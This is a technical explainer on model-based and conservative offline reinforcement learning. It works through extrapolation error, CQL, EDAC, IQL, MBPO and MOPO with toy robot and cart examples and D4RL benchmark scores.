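# Model-based offline reinforcement learning: uncertainty in learned dynamics models and the conservative alternatives

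## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot try actions and has to produce the best policy it can from a fixed dataset of recorded experience. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as one motivating case. Hospitals hold long records of treatments and outcomes, but nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients so that it could learn from the results.

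Suppose engineers have run a two-legged robot for some months with a series of controllers, most of them mediocre, and kept a log. The log records a transition for every fraction of a second: the state (joint angles and velocities), the action (motor torques), the reward (for example, forward speed minus a penalty for energy use) and the next state. Together, the old controllers make up the behaviour policy. The engineers now want to use the log to learn a controller that walks better, without risking damage to the robot.

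### States, values and updates

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution $T(s' \mid s, a)$ over next states, a reward function $r(s, a)$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. Its discounted return is the sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the goal is to find a policy that maximizes expected return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

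Most algorithms work through the Q-function. $Q(s, a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Because the return from now equals one reward plus the discounted return from the next state, the algorithm can learn Q from single transitions, using the Bellman update:

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

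The values of $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ come from the log, and $a'$ comes from the current policy. The right-hand side, called the target, contains another estimate from the same Q-function. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping.

Actor-critic training alternates this update, which moves the critic (a network for Q) towards its Bellman targets, with a second step. The second step shifts the actor (a network for the policy) towards actions to which the critic gives higher values, so it implicitly maximises the Q-value over actions. Q-learning, an older method, has no separate actor and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the most important actor-critic algorithm for what follows.

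The update does not require the logged action to come from the policy being trained. In principle, an engineer could therefore load the robot's log into SAC, switch off data collection and train on the log alone.

### An action missing from the log

A simplified version of the robot has two states, upright and leaning, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In either state it can step, which earns a reward of 1 and moves it to the other state. When leaning, it can also lunge, but this makes it fall, which earns nothing and ends the run, so the true value of lunging is 0. The old controllers always stepped, so the log contains no lunges. Stepping forever is worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$.

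Now run Q-learning on this log with a table of values that starts from arbitrary numbers, and let the entry for lunging happen to start at 50. No logged transition begins with a lunge, so no update ever touches that entry. The entries for stepping, however, bootstrap from it:

- $Q(\text{upright, step}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 50 = 46$
- $Q(\text{leaning, step}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 46 = 42.4$

The values in the table then stop changing, with lunging at 50 and stepping at 42.4, so the learned policy takes one step, lunges and falls. Its actual return is 1, compared with the predicted 46 and the 10 that the walk recorded in the log would have earned.

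If the entry had started at 5, both steps would have settled at 10 and the policy would not have chosen the lunge. Only guesses above 10 change the result, so maximisation turns error into overestimation. If the leaning robot had two untried moves, both worth 0, with starting guesses of −20 and +20, the guesses would be right on average, but the maximum would select +20 and pass it back to every state that leads to the leaning state.

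In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this assignment of unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data "extrapolation error". They also generalized the example by proving that Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of a different decision process, where every missing pair ends the run and gives its starting value as the reward.

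The error can be worse with a neural network, because training on logged actions also changes the estimates for similar actions that are missing from the data. Suppose the network's estimate for the lunge is always 1.3 times its estimate for a step from the same state. Each pass through the two states then multiplies the old estimate by $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1.3 = 1.053$ and adds 1.9, so the values grow without limit.

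### Why the error corrects itself online and persists offline

A robot that is still collecting data corrects this error by acting on it. The inflated estimate makes the robot lunge and fall, which adds a transition with zero reward to the data. The entry for lunging then drops towards 0, and the entries for the steps settle at 10. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the policy to explore unfamiliar states and actions. Offline, the robot never tries the lunge during training, so the estimate of 50 is not corrected.

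Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG. In the most informative one, two agents trained simultaneously on the same growing dataset, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did markedly worse in every trial. Since both used the same data and algorithm, data quality cannot explain the gap. In another experiment, the agent trained on a million transitions from an expert, but it soon began choosing actions the expert never took and failed to learn.

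Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same pattern with SAC on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The real returns were negative while the Q-values became enormous. Adding data did not close the gap, which distinguishes the problem from ordinary overfitting. Levine and colleagues use the term "unlearning" for the resulting curve, in which the return improves at first and then collapses as training continues. Someone working offline cannot measure the real return, so they cannot tell when to stop training.

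### Support and distribution shift

The support of a dataset is the set of states and actions that it covers. Continuous torques rarely repeat exactly, so coverage has to be defined with a threshold. Kumar and colleagues keep a policy within the support by allowing only actions whose probability density under the behaviour policy is above some small $\varepsilon$. This constraint is looser than imitation. If the old controllers picked among ten gaits at random, a policy that always uses the best of the ten stays within the support and walks better than the controllers did on average.

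Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the dataset and those that the learned policy visits. It affects the plain offline algorithm both during training and after deployment. During training, the states all come from the dataset, and only the action $a'$ in the Bellman target can be unfamiliar, as with the lunge. After deployment, the states shift as well, because one odd step puts the robot in a posture that the dataset does not cover, and the next step is then likely to be even odder.

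Such mistakes accumulate most clearly in imitation learning, where the learner gets the correct action for every logged state. Levine and colleagues cite a bound for this case. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the log, the number of mistakes over $H$ steps can grow as $\epsilon H^2$. If it can also collect correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the growth is only $\epsilon H$. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 100,000, these expressions give 10 mistakes and 0.01 mistakes, respectively, ignoring constants.

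A policy must shift somewhat from the logged behavior to improve on it. Some of the improvement may need no new actions. If one run in the log goes from A to B and another from B to C, a policy can join them and go from A to C. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this stitching in *D4RL*. Improvement beyond stitching and selecting among logged behavior requires some estimate of what happens outside the log.

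### Two families of methods

Model-free methods learn the Q-function directly from logged transitions. To handle actions missing from the data, they either keep the policy close to the behaviour policy or keep the estimated values of unfamiliar actions low, as conservative Q-learning (CQL) does.

Model-based methods first fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. For the leaning robot, the model predicts what follows a lunge, and the Q-function can train on that prediction instead of keeping an arbitrary number. But the prediction may be wrong, and a policy trained inside the model will tend to find errors that increase its imagined reward, which is called model exploitation. To counter this, MOPO subtracts a penalty from imagined reward where the model seems unreliable, and COMBO keeps values low on imagined data.

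Both build on a procedure called model-based policy optimisation, or MBPO, which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, designed for online use. Its ancestor is Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm of the early 1990s, in which a learned model supplied one-step predictions from states already visited, as extra training data for Q-learning. MBPO extends the single step to a short rollout. In the offline form that Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out as the common base of these methods, the loop runs as follows:

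1. Fit the dynamics model to the log by supervised learning.
2. Initialise a policy and a Q-function at random, and create an empty buffer for imagined transitions.
3. Draw states from the log. From each one, run the current policy inside the model for $k$ steps and store the imagined transitions in the buffer.
4. Draw batches that mix logged and imagined transitions in a fixed ratio, and train the Q-function and the policy on them with an actor-critic algorithm, usually SAC.
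5. Return to step 3 with the updated policy, and repeat until training ends.

The online version also acts in the real environment during every round and refits the model to the enlarged dataset. The offline version performs step 1 only once, so it has no new data to correct the model's errors.

The model in step 1 is normally an ensemble of several networks trained separately on the same data. In MBPO, each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward, and the distribution's variance can represent randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty). Disagreement between the networks reflects a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). At each step of a rollout, MBPO picks one network at random to make the prediction.

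The rollouts are short because an error in one predicted posture carries into the next prediction and compounds. Janner and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return, and for full-length rollouts the model-error term scales with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Starting from logged states lets the algorithm replace a few long rollouts with many short ones, spread over all the postures in the log. It can then learn a 1,000-step walk from much shorter fragments, because the Q-function estimates the return after step $k$.

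### The D4RL datasets and the normalised score

Most of the evidence in this field comes from one benchmark, the D4RL collection that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. It includes mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen and traffic control, but model-based papers lean heavily on its locomotion tasks. These use three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d. For each robot there are four main datasets:

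| Dataset | Origin of the data | Transitions (HalfCheetah) | SAC, offline | MBPO, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialised policy | 1,000,000 | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| medium | one policy from a SAC run stopped early | 1,000,000 | −4.3 | 28.3 |
| medium-replay | everything recorded while training up to the medium level | 101,000 | −2.4 | 47.3 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert data and weaker data | 2,000,000 | 1.8 | 9.7 |

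The medium-replay dataset, which some early papers call "mixed", is smaller than the medium dataset but more varied, because it contains data from every stage of a policy's learning.

The last two columns give normalised scores on HalfCheetah. The formula is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

where the random return belongs to an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random and the expert return, on these tasks, to a SAC agent trained online. For HalfCheetah the two are about −280 and 12,135, so a return of 5,232 becomes a score of 44.4. The scale has no ceiling at 100 and no floor at 0. A negative score means that the policy did worse than flailing.

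The scores come from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which took the SAC figures from the benchmark's own results and ran MBPO without any protection against model exploitation. SAC fails on three of the four datasets, as the example of the lunging robot suggests it would. It probably scores respectably on the random data for a related reason, since a policy that acts at random leaves few actions untried. MBPO does better, but not reliably. Its score of 28.3 on the medium dataset is an average over six training runs with a standard deviation of 22.7.

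Two features of the benchmark affect how well its results generalize. Researchers can tune a method by testing it in the simulator, which someone with only a fixed dataset cannot do. To address this, Fu and colleagues proposed tuning on some tasks and reporting results on others. They also acknowledged that their tasks barely test how methods handle randomness in the environment, which matters in medicine and finance.

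D4RL is old for a machine learning benchmark, and its locomotion data depend on software that nobody maintains, but it is still the common benchmark. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses the medium and medium-expert sets for all three robots. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues called D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark" in *Minari* (November 2026), which presents a library meant to modernise it. Scores on Minari's own locomotion datasets are not directly comparable with D4RL scores. Minari's reference experts earn 1.34 times the return of D4RL's on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 on Minari means a faster robot than the same score on D4RL.

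## Conservatism without a dynamics model

Conservatism, also called pessimism, means deliberately underestimating the value of what the data do not cover. A learned estimate $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is conservative if, with high probability, $\hat V^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s)$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, or the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the policy's actions. An arbitrarily low estimate would satisfy this definition, so a useful method must also stay close to the true value where data are plentiful.

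Why err on purpose? Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, answer with an inequality. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected return, $\hat J(\pi)$ its estimate, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest estimate. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \min_\pi \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi)\big] + \max_\pi \big[\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big]$$

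The first term is small as long as one good policy is not badly underestimated, but the second is small only if no policy is badly overestimated. For the robot that lunged, the best policy had a true return of 10, while the chosen policy had an estimated return of 46 and a true return of 1. The bound is therefore −36 + 45 = 9, which equals the return the robot lost. If the entry for lunging had started at −1,000 instead of 50, the estimate would have been much less accurate, but the robot would have lost nothing.

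Model-free methods apply conservatism in different places. BEAR and BRAC keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, CQL lowers the values of unseen actions, and EDAC takes the minimum over an ensemble of Q-functions. IQL avoids evaluating unseen actions.

### Holding the policy near the data

In 2019, Kumar and colleagues introduced BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), an algorithm designed to keep the learned policy within the support of the data. They proved a bound on the final error with two parts that trade off against each other, since allowing more policies lets the Bellman targets move further from the data but allowing fewer may exclude good policies.

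BEAR measures the distance between the logged actions and the learned policy's actions using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The behaviour policy's exact probabilities are unknown, but the MMD requires only samples from each distribution. When the MMD exceeds a threshold, the algorithm increases the weight of the penalty on it.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put BEAR and its relatives into one framework, BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic). In one version the actor maximises the Q-value minus $\alpha D(\pi, \pi_\beta)$, where $D$ is some measure of distance from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ and $\alpha$ a weight. Another version also puts the penalty into the Bellman target:

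$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\big[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha D(\pi(\cdot \mid s'), \pi_\beta(\cdot \mid s'))\,\big]$$

This penalizes the policy for entering states where it will later depart from the logged actions. The simplest related method is TD3+BC. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its actor penalty as the squared difference between the policy's action and the logged one.

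BEAR worked differently from its description. At the recommended threshold, Wu and colleagues saw the weight on the constraint penalty rise throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty, and a fixed weight did slightly better. But they found good fixed weights through a grid search over five penalty strengths and six learning rates, choosing the settings that scored best in the simulator, and those scores aren't available offline.

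Constraining the policy also gives incomplete protection, because it stops the policy from choosing an overvalued action but doesn't correct the action's estimated value. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, Q-values can still diverge with such a constraint. On expert data from Hopper, BEAR's Q-function gave the best of a few random actions a higher value than the expert actions in the dataset. This difference grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse.

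### Lowering the values of unseen actions

That Hopper comparison comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced CQL. Their method leaves the policy alone and changes the loss that trains the Q-function:

$$\min_Q\; \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y(s,a))^2\big]$$

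Here $D$ is the log, $y(s,a)$ is the Bellman target and $\mu(a \mid s)$ is a sampling distribution over actions, for instance a uniform one. The squared term is ordinary training. The bracket pushes values down on actions drawn from $\mu$ and up on actions from the log, with strength $\beta$. (The paper writes $\alpha$ for this coefficient. The subscript in $\pi_\beta$ is only a label.)

In a table, where each entry can move freely, the minimum has a closed form. At a given state, the entry for action $a$ contributes

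$$\beta\,\big[\mu(a \mid s) - \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big]\,Q(s,a) + \tfrac12\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big]^2$$

because the log contains that action with frequency $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \beta\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

So the learned value is the Bellman target minus a penalty, and the penalty depends on how much more often $\mu$ picks the action than the old controllers did. Suppose they took one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and $\mu$ picks each half the time:

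| Action | $\pi_\beta$ | $\mu$ | $\mu/\pi_\beta - 1$ | Change to the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.44 | raised by 0.44β |
| rare | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | lowered by 4β |

The two changes cancel when averaged with the behaviour policy's weights (0.9 × 0.44 = 0.1 × 4), but the average value under $\mu$ drops by 1.78β. The factor 1.78 is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of their difference that is zero only when they are identical. Bootstrapping accumulates the drop, so if every state were like this one, the total would be 1.78β/(1 − γ), or 178β at γ = 0.99.

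For an action that never occurs in the log, such as the lunge, the squared term vanishes and only the downward push remains. In a table, the action's Q-value would keep falling as long as $\mu$ kept sampling it. The usual version of CQL reduces this effect by making $\mu$'s probabilities proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. With Q-values of 50 for lunging and 42.4 for stepping, lunging gets 99.95% of the weight and almost all of the push. Once its Q-value is 10 points below that of stepping, lunging gets about 0.005% of the weight. The change adds about 20 lines of code to SAC.

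### When the lower bound holds

The central theorem of Kumar and colleagues on CQL states that $\hat V^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s)$ at every state in the log, with high probability, under four conditions:

- The sampling distribution is the policy under evaluation, $\mu = \pi$.
- Every action has a positive frequency at every logged state. This excludes the lunge, the very case that motivated the method.
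- The Q-function is a table. The paper extends the result to linear functions and to some neural networks, and leaves a rigorous analysis of deep networks for future work.
- $\beta$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error. The threshold shrinks as the log grows, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits to a state. If the Bellman targets had no sampling error, any positive $\beta$ would do.

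The bound applies to the policy's average value, not to individual actions, which is why the estimate for the common action in the table above could go up. Without the upward push on logged actions, the bound would hold for every action separately but would be much looser. A further theorem covers a policy that is still learning, but it requires the policy to change slowly, so the CQL experiments used a lower learning rate for the policy than for the Q-function.

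The CQL paper tests whether the bound holds with neural networks by comparing predicted values with real discounted returns on three Hopper datasets. CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 too low, and without the upward push they were 23 to 157 too low. BEAR's predictions were 4 to 1,399 too high. Taking the minimum over 20 Q-functions gave predictions at least 2,400 too high, and 885,000 too high on one dataset. Three datasets from a single robot are thin evidence for a general property, but the errors all have the sign the theory predicts.

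### Taking the minimum over an ensemble

Those numbers made ensembles look hopeless. A year later An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, showed that 20 had simply been too few. Their SAC-N is plain SAC with N Q-functions instead of two, and the lowest of the N estimates goes into the Bellman target and the actor's objective. On logged actions the networks agree, because training pulls them all to the same targets. On unfamiliar actions they differ, and the minimum falls well below the average. If the estimates follow a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

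$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_j Q_j\Big] \approx m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\pi$ is for once the number 3.14. The factor in front of $\sigma$ is 0.60 for two networks, 1.56 for ten and 3.03 for five hundred. N is therefore a dial for conservatism, and a stiff one, since going from ten networks to five hundred only doubles the penalty.

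SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks on the Hopper tasks. An and colleagues traced this to the slopes of the Q-functions. The networks give the same value at a logged action, and their slopes there often point the same way. In a direction where all the slopes agree, the estimates stay close together even when they are far from the true value, so taking the minimum adds no penalty. EDAC, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic, adds a loss term that makes the slopes at logged actions point in different directions. It needed fewer than 50 networks and trained faster than CQL. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents EDAC as the remedy for the large number of networks SAC-N needs.

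EDAC's policy also chose actions further from the logged ones than CQL's did, and it scored higher on average. An and colleagues use this result to argue that CQL discourages unseen actions whether they are good or bad. If the networks can predict an unfamiliar action's value with confidence, the policy should be free to take it.

### Never querying an unseen action

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed the cause of the trouble, the policy's own action $a'$ in the Bellman target. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) replaces $Q(s',a')$ in the target with a separate network $V(s')$, and trains that network only on logged actions:

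$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\;u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, the loss is ordinary squared error and V(s) is the average value of the logged actions. When τ is above 0.5, the loss gives more weight to actions better than V(s) than to worse ones, so V(s) moves up towards the value of the best logged action and reaches it in the limit τ → 1. Statisticians call this estimate an expectile. If the log contains two actions equally often, worth 0 and 10, the estimate is 5 at τ = 0.5 and 9 at τ = 0.9.

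The separate network lets IQL take the expectile over actions only and average over next states as usual. Applying the same lopsided loss directly to the Bellman targets would overvalue an action that once happened to lead to a good next state. With exact values, V(s) never exceeds the optimal value of the best action within the data's support. To obtain a policy, IQL imitates the logged actions, giving exponentially more weight to those whose Q-value exceeds V(s), so the policy also stays near the data.

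These methods still need tuning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and avoiding being misled by noise in a finite sample. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ reduced IQL's total score by 16%.

### Is an uncertainty estimate really unnecessary?

*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues), which later extended CQL to imagined data, describes CQL as needing no explicit uncertainty quantification. This is literally true, since the loss contains two averages of Q and no uncertainty estimate. CQL does not even have to estimate the behaviour policy, because samples from the log are enough. This was attractive in 2020 because methods that relied on uncertainty estimates had generally done badly offline.

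But somebody still has to decide how conservative to be:

| Method | What it changes | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|
| BEAR | the actor's objective | the permitted distance from logged actions |
| BRAC | the actor's objective, and optionally the Bellman target | the weight α and the measure of distance |
| CQL | the loss for the Q-function | β and μ |
| EDAC | the Bellman target, the actor's objective and the loss | N and the weight on diversity |
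| IQL | the Bellman target | τ and how selectively to imitate |

In CQL's theory, the threshold for $\beta$ depends on the number of visits to each state and a constant for how noisy rewards and transitions are, so anyone who could compute it would already have an uncertainty estimate. In practice, people tune $\beta$ or let an algorithm adjust it until the gap between the two averages reaches a target they choose. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call CQL highly sensitive to $\beta$. They compute value targets from longer stretches of logged trajectories, which moves the learned values towards those of the behaviour policy, so a mild penalty is enough.

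Buckman and colleagues prove that penalising distance from the behaviour policy is a special case of penalising uncertainty, with a trivial uncertainty function that assigns the same uncertainty to any departure from the log. They class BEAR and BRAC as close to this family of behaviour-penalising methods. CQL is also close, because in the tabular case its policy maximises the return estimated from the log minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy.

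Such a stand-in ignores how much data there is. The penalty of $4\beta$ in the worked example depends only on the ratio 0.5/0.1, so it is the same whether the log contains the rare action ten times or a hundred thousand times. Theory allows a smaller $\beta$ for a larger log, but the same $\beta$ has to be used in every state. An ensemble does respond to the amount of data, and EDAC's success shows that an uncertainty estimate can work offline. However, EDAC estimates uncertainty about values, while MOPO needs an estimate for the dynamics. The claim that conservatism needs no uncertainty estimate is therefore true of CQL's loss but misleading about the choice of $\beta$.

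### Good actions that the log rarely contains

Suppose the old controllers took a long stride in 10% of the cases where the robot was leaning, and stepped otherwise. The stride is better, with a Bellman target of 13 compared with 10 for the step. With β = 1 and a uniform $\mu$, CQL assigns 13 − 4 = 9 to the stride and 10.44 to the step, so the robot keeps stepping. Letting $\mu$ follow the Q-values narrows the difference to 0.39, but the step still has the higher value. IQL has a milder form of the same problem. If the action taken 10% of the time is worth 10 and the other is worth 0, V(s) is only 2.1 at τ = 0.7 and 5 at τ = 0.9.

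The stride may be easy to predict, since the same legs and floor govern both movements and a few hundred strides might be enough to learn where one leads. CQL's loss has no term that depends on this predictability. EDAC should do better here, because its networks would have trained on many strides and would mostly give similar estimates for them.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports results that fit this account. On mixtures of expert and random data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. Expert actions become rare in such mixtures, so CQL penalizes them. However, a larger random share can also mean fewer expert examples, so the experiment does not isolate the penalty as the cause.

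The limitation on states is harder to overcome than the one on actions, and it applies to EDAC and IQL as well. All these methods draw their states from the log, and CQL restricts $\mu$ to logged states by design. If the robot stumbles into a posture that the old controllers never reached, the network extrapolates its Q-values there, with no Bellman target or penalty to constrain them. Yu and colleagues attribute model-free methods' tendency to be overly conservative to this restriction. A recovery from the stumble might be simple to work out from the mechanics of the legs, but a model-free method cannot learn its value until the log contains one.

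## Why a dynamics model may generalise beyond the data

A dynamics model could supply the recovery missing from the data, because a network that has learned how legs move by training on thousands of ordinary steps may also correctly predict what follows a stumble. But the prediction may be wrong, and a toy problem shows how each outcome arises.

### A cart on a line

A cart moves along numbered positions. Its action $a$ is −1, 0 or +1, and the true dynamics are $s' = s + a$. Arriving at a charger at position 3 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. All other rewards are 0. The engineers know this reward rule, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The old controllers started on both sides of the charger but only waited (0) or moved right (+1).

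Three transitions in the log determine the weights of a linear model $\hat s' = w_0 + w_1 s + w_2 a$: waiting at position 0 gives $w_0 = 0$, waiting at position 1 gives $w_1 = 1$, and moving right from position 0 gives $w_2 = 1$. The model therefore predicts that action −1 moves the cart from 5 to 4 and from 4 to 3, although the log contains no leftward move. Q-learning in the model gives $Q(4, -1) = 1$ and $Q(5, -1) = 0.9$, both correct.

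Tabular Q-learning on the log itself leaves the entries for −1 at their arbitrary starting values, as it did with the lunge. A fairer comparison is with a method that also extrapolates, for example by fitting a straight line through the values of the two logged actions at each position. But from position 5, the cart never reaches the charger by waiting or moving right, so both actions are worth 0 and the fitted line gives 0 for −1 as well. These zeros satisfy the Bellman equation on every logged transition to the right of the charger, so more training doesn't change them. Extrapolation works here for an action's effect but not for its value, because the effect is the same at every position while the value depends on which side of the charger the cart is on.

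If there were a wall between 4 and 5 that no logged run had touched, the linear model would still predict a move from 5 to 4, so the policy would push against the wall forever and earn 0 instead of the predicted 0.9. The log fits a world with the wall and a world without it equally well. Limited data therefore cannot single out one dynamics model, which is the starting point of *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also objects to the usual response, heavy pessimism, because it sacrifices generalisation. A cart that avoids every unrecorded move never gets stuck at the wall, but it also never reaches the charger when there is no wall.

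### MBPO against SAC without protection

MBPO's lead over SAC on the HalfCheetah data mostly holds for the other robots too. MBPO beat SAC on 11 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets in *MOPO*, and averaged 23.5 across all 12 against SAC's 4.1. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that model-based methods suit the offline setting particularly well.

In the same results, using a model made an unprotected algorithm fail less badly but did not make it better than copying the logged actions. Behavioural cloning, which does only that, averaged 25.1 on these datasets, while BEAR averaged 26.3 and BRAC-v, the version of BRAC with the penalty in the Bellman target, averaged 30.0. MBPO also needed its ensemble, as its return on the HalfCheetah medium-replay data fell from 5,598 to 2,247 with a single network.

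### More supervision, stabler training, better uncertainty

Yu and colleagues gave three reasons to expect an advantage from a dynamics model. One is that the model learns from every transition, even when rewards are sparse. Most transitions in the cart's log have a reward of 0, but each still records where the cart went. A state made of $d$ numbers also provides $d$ training targets per transition, while a Q-function gets only one. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) cites a result for linear systems with quadratic costs in which the gap in data requirements between the two approaches grows in proportion to $d$, and attributes most of that gap to this difference in supervision.

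Extra targets help only if they concern something that matters for reward. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, 2018) point out that a model usually has more parameters to fit, and that learning it can waste effort on unimportant parts of the environment. They add that model-based and model-free methods are almost equally data-efficient when states and actions fit in a table. Sparse reward cannot explain the D4RL results either, since the running robots earn reward at every step.

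A dynamics model may also generalise beyond the data because fitting it is stable. Its target, the next state in the log, stays fixed during training, whereas a Bellman target moves with the Q-function that it trains. However, MBPO and MOPO then train a Q-function by bootstrapping on imagined transitions, and this second stage is unstable. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) reports that MBPO, with the same settings that succeed on the OpenAI Gym robots, failed to improve its policy at all on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. Removing the updates on imagined data turns MBPO back into SAC, so the paper attributes the failure to those updates. MBPO failed even though its agents were still collecting real data, which offline agents cannot do.

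The last reason, that uncertainty estimation works well for supervised models and poorly for values, was a fair summary in early 2020, but EDAC's results a year later weakened it considerably. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a total of 793.5 over the 12 D4RL datasets for PBRL, another model-free method that penalises disagreement among Q-functions, against 610.0 for MOPO. The remaining argument is that dynamics ensembles need fewer networks. MOPO trains seven and keeps the best five, while value ensembles have needed dozens or hundreds.

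In their conclusion, Yu and colleagues list the same three reasons only as potential factors. They concede that uncertainty estimation does not explain the entire difference, or why model-free methods could not benefit from it too. They leave the source of the advantage as an open theoretical question.

### What a model can rule out

Value functions generalise as well, so why should a model's generalisation be worth more? Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, answer with a theorem about elimination. Take a set of candidate environments, all deterministic and with the same reward function. Each has its own optimal Q-function. A learner can use a log $D$ to discard every Q-function that violates the Bellman equation on a logged transition, which is close to what Q-learning does when it runs to convergence. Call the remaining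 set $H_B(D)$. Alternatively, it can discard every environment that contradicts a logged transition and keep the Q-functions of the others, $H_M(D)$. Then

$$H_M(D) \subseteq H_B(D)$$

and for some candidates and some logs $H_M(D)$ is strictly smaller.

The cart example shows how a transition can provide information about the dynamics even when its value does not. Suppose there are two candidate dynamics. In one, −1 moves the cart left, and in the other the reverse gear is broken and −1 does nothing. The log contains leftward moves, but only from a fenced yard with no charger in it. Every value in the yard is 0 under both candidates, so the Bellman equation reduces to $0 = 0.9 \times 0$ and eliminates neither. But a single recorded leftward move shows that the reverse gear works, which also rules out the Q-function that gives position 5 a value of 0.

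The third part of the theorem limits the other two. If the candidates include every possible mapping from state-action pairs to next states, as a table does, the two sets are equal and using a model has no advantage. A model also has no advantage for evaluating a fixed policy when both it and the value function are linear, because both methods give the same solution. The advantage comes from structure in the candidates, such as a rule that −1 has the same effect everywhere. Someone has to build that structure in or hope that a neural network finds it.

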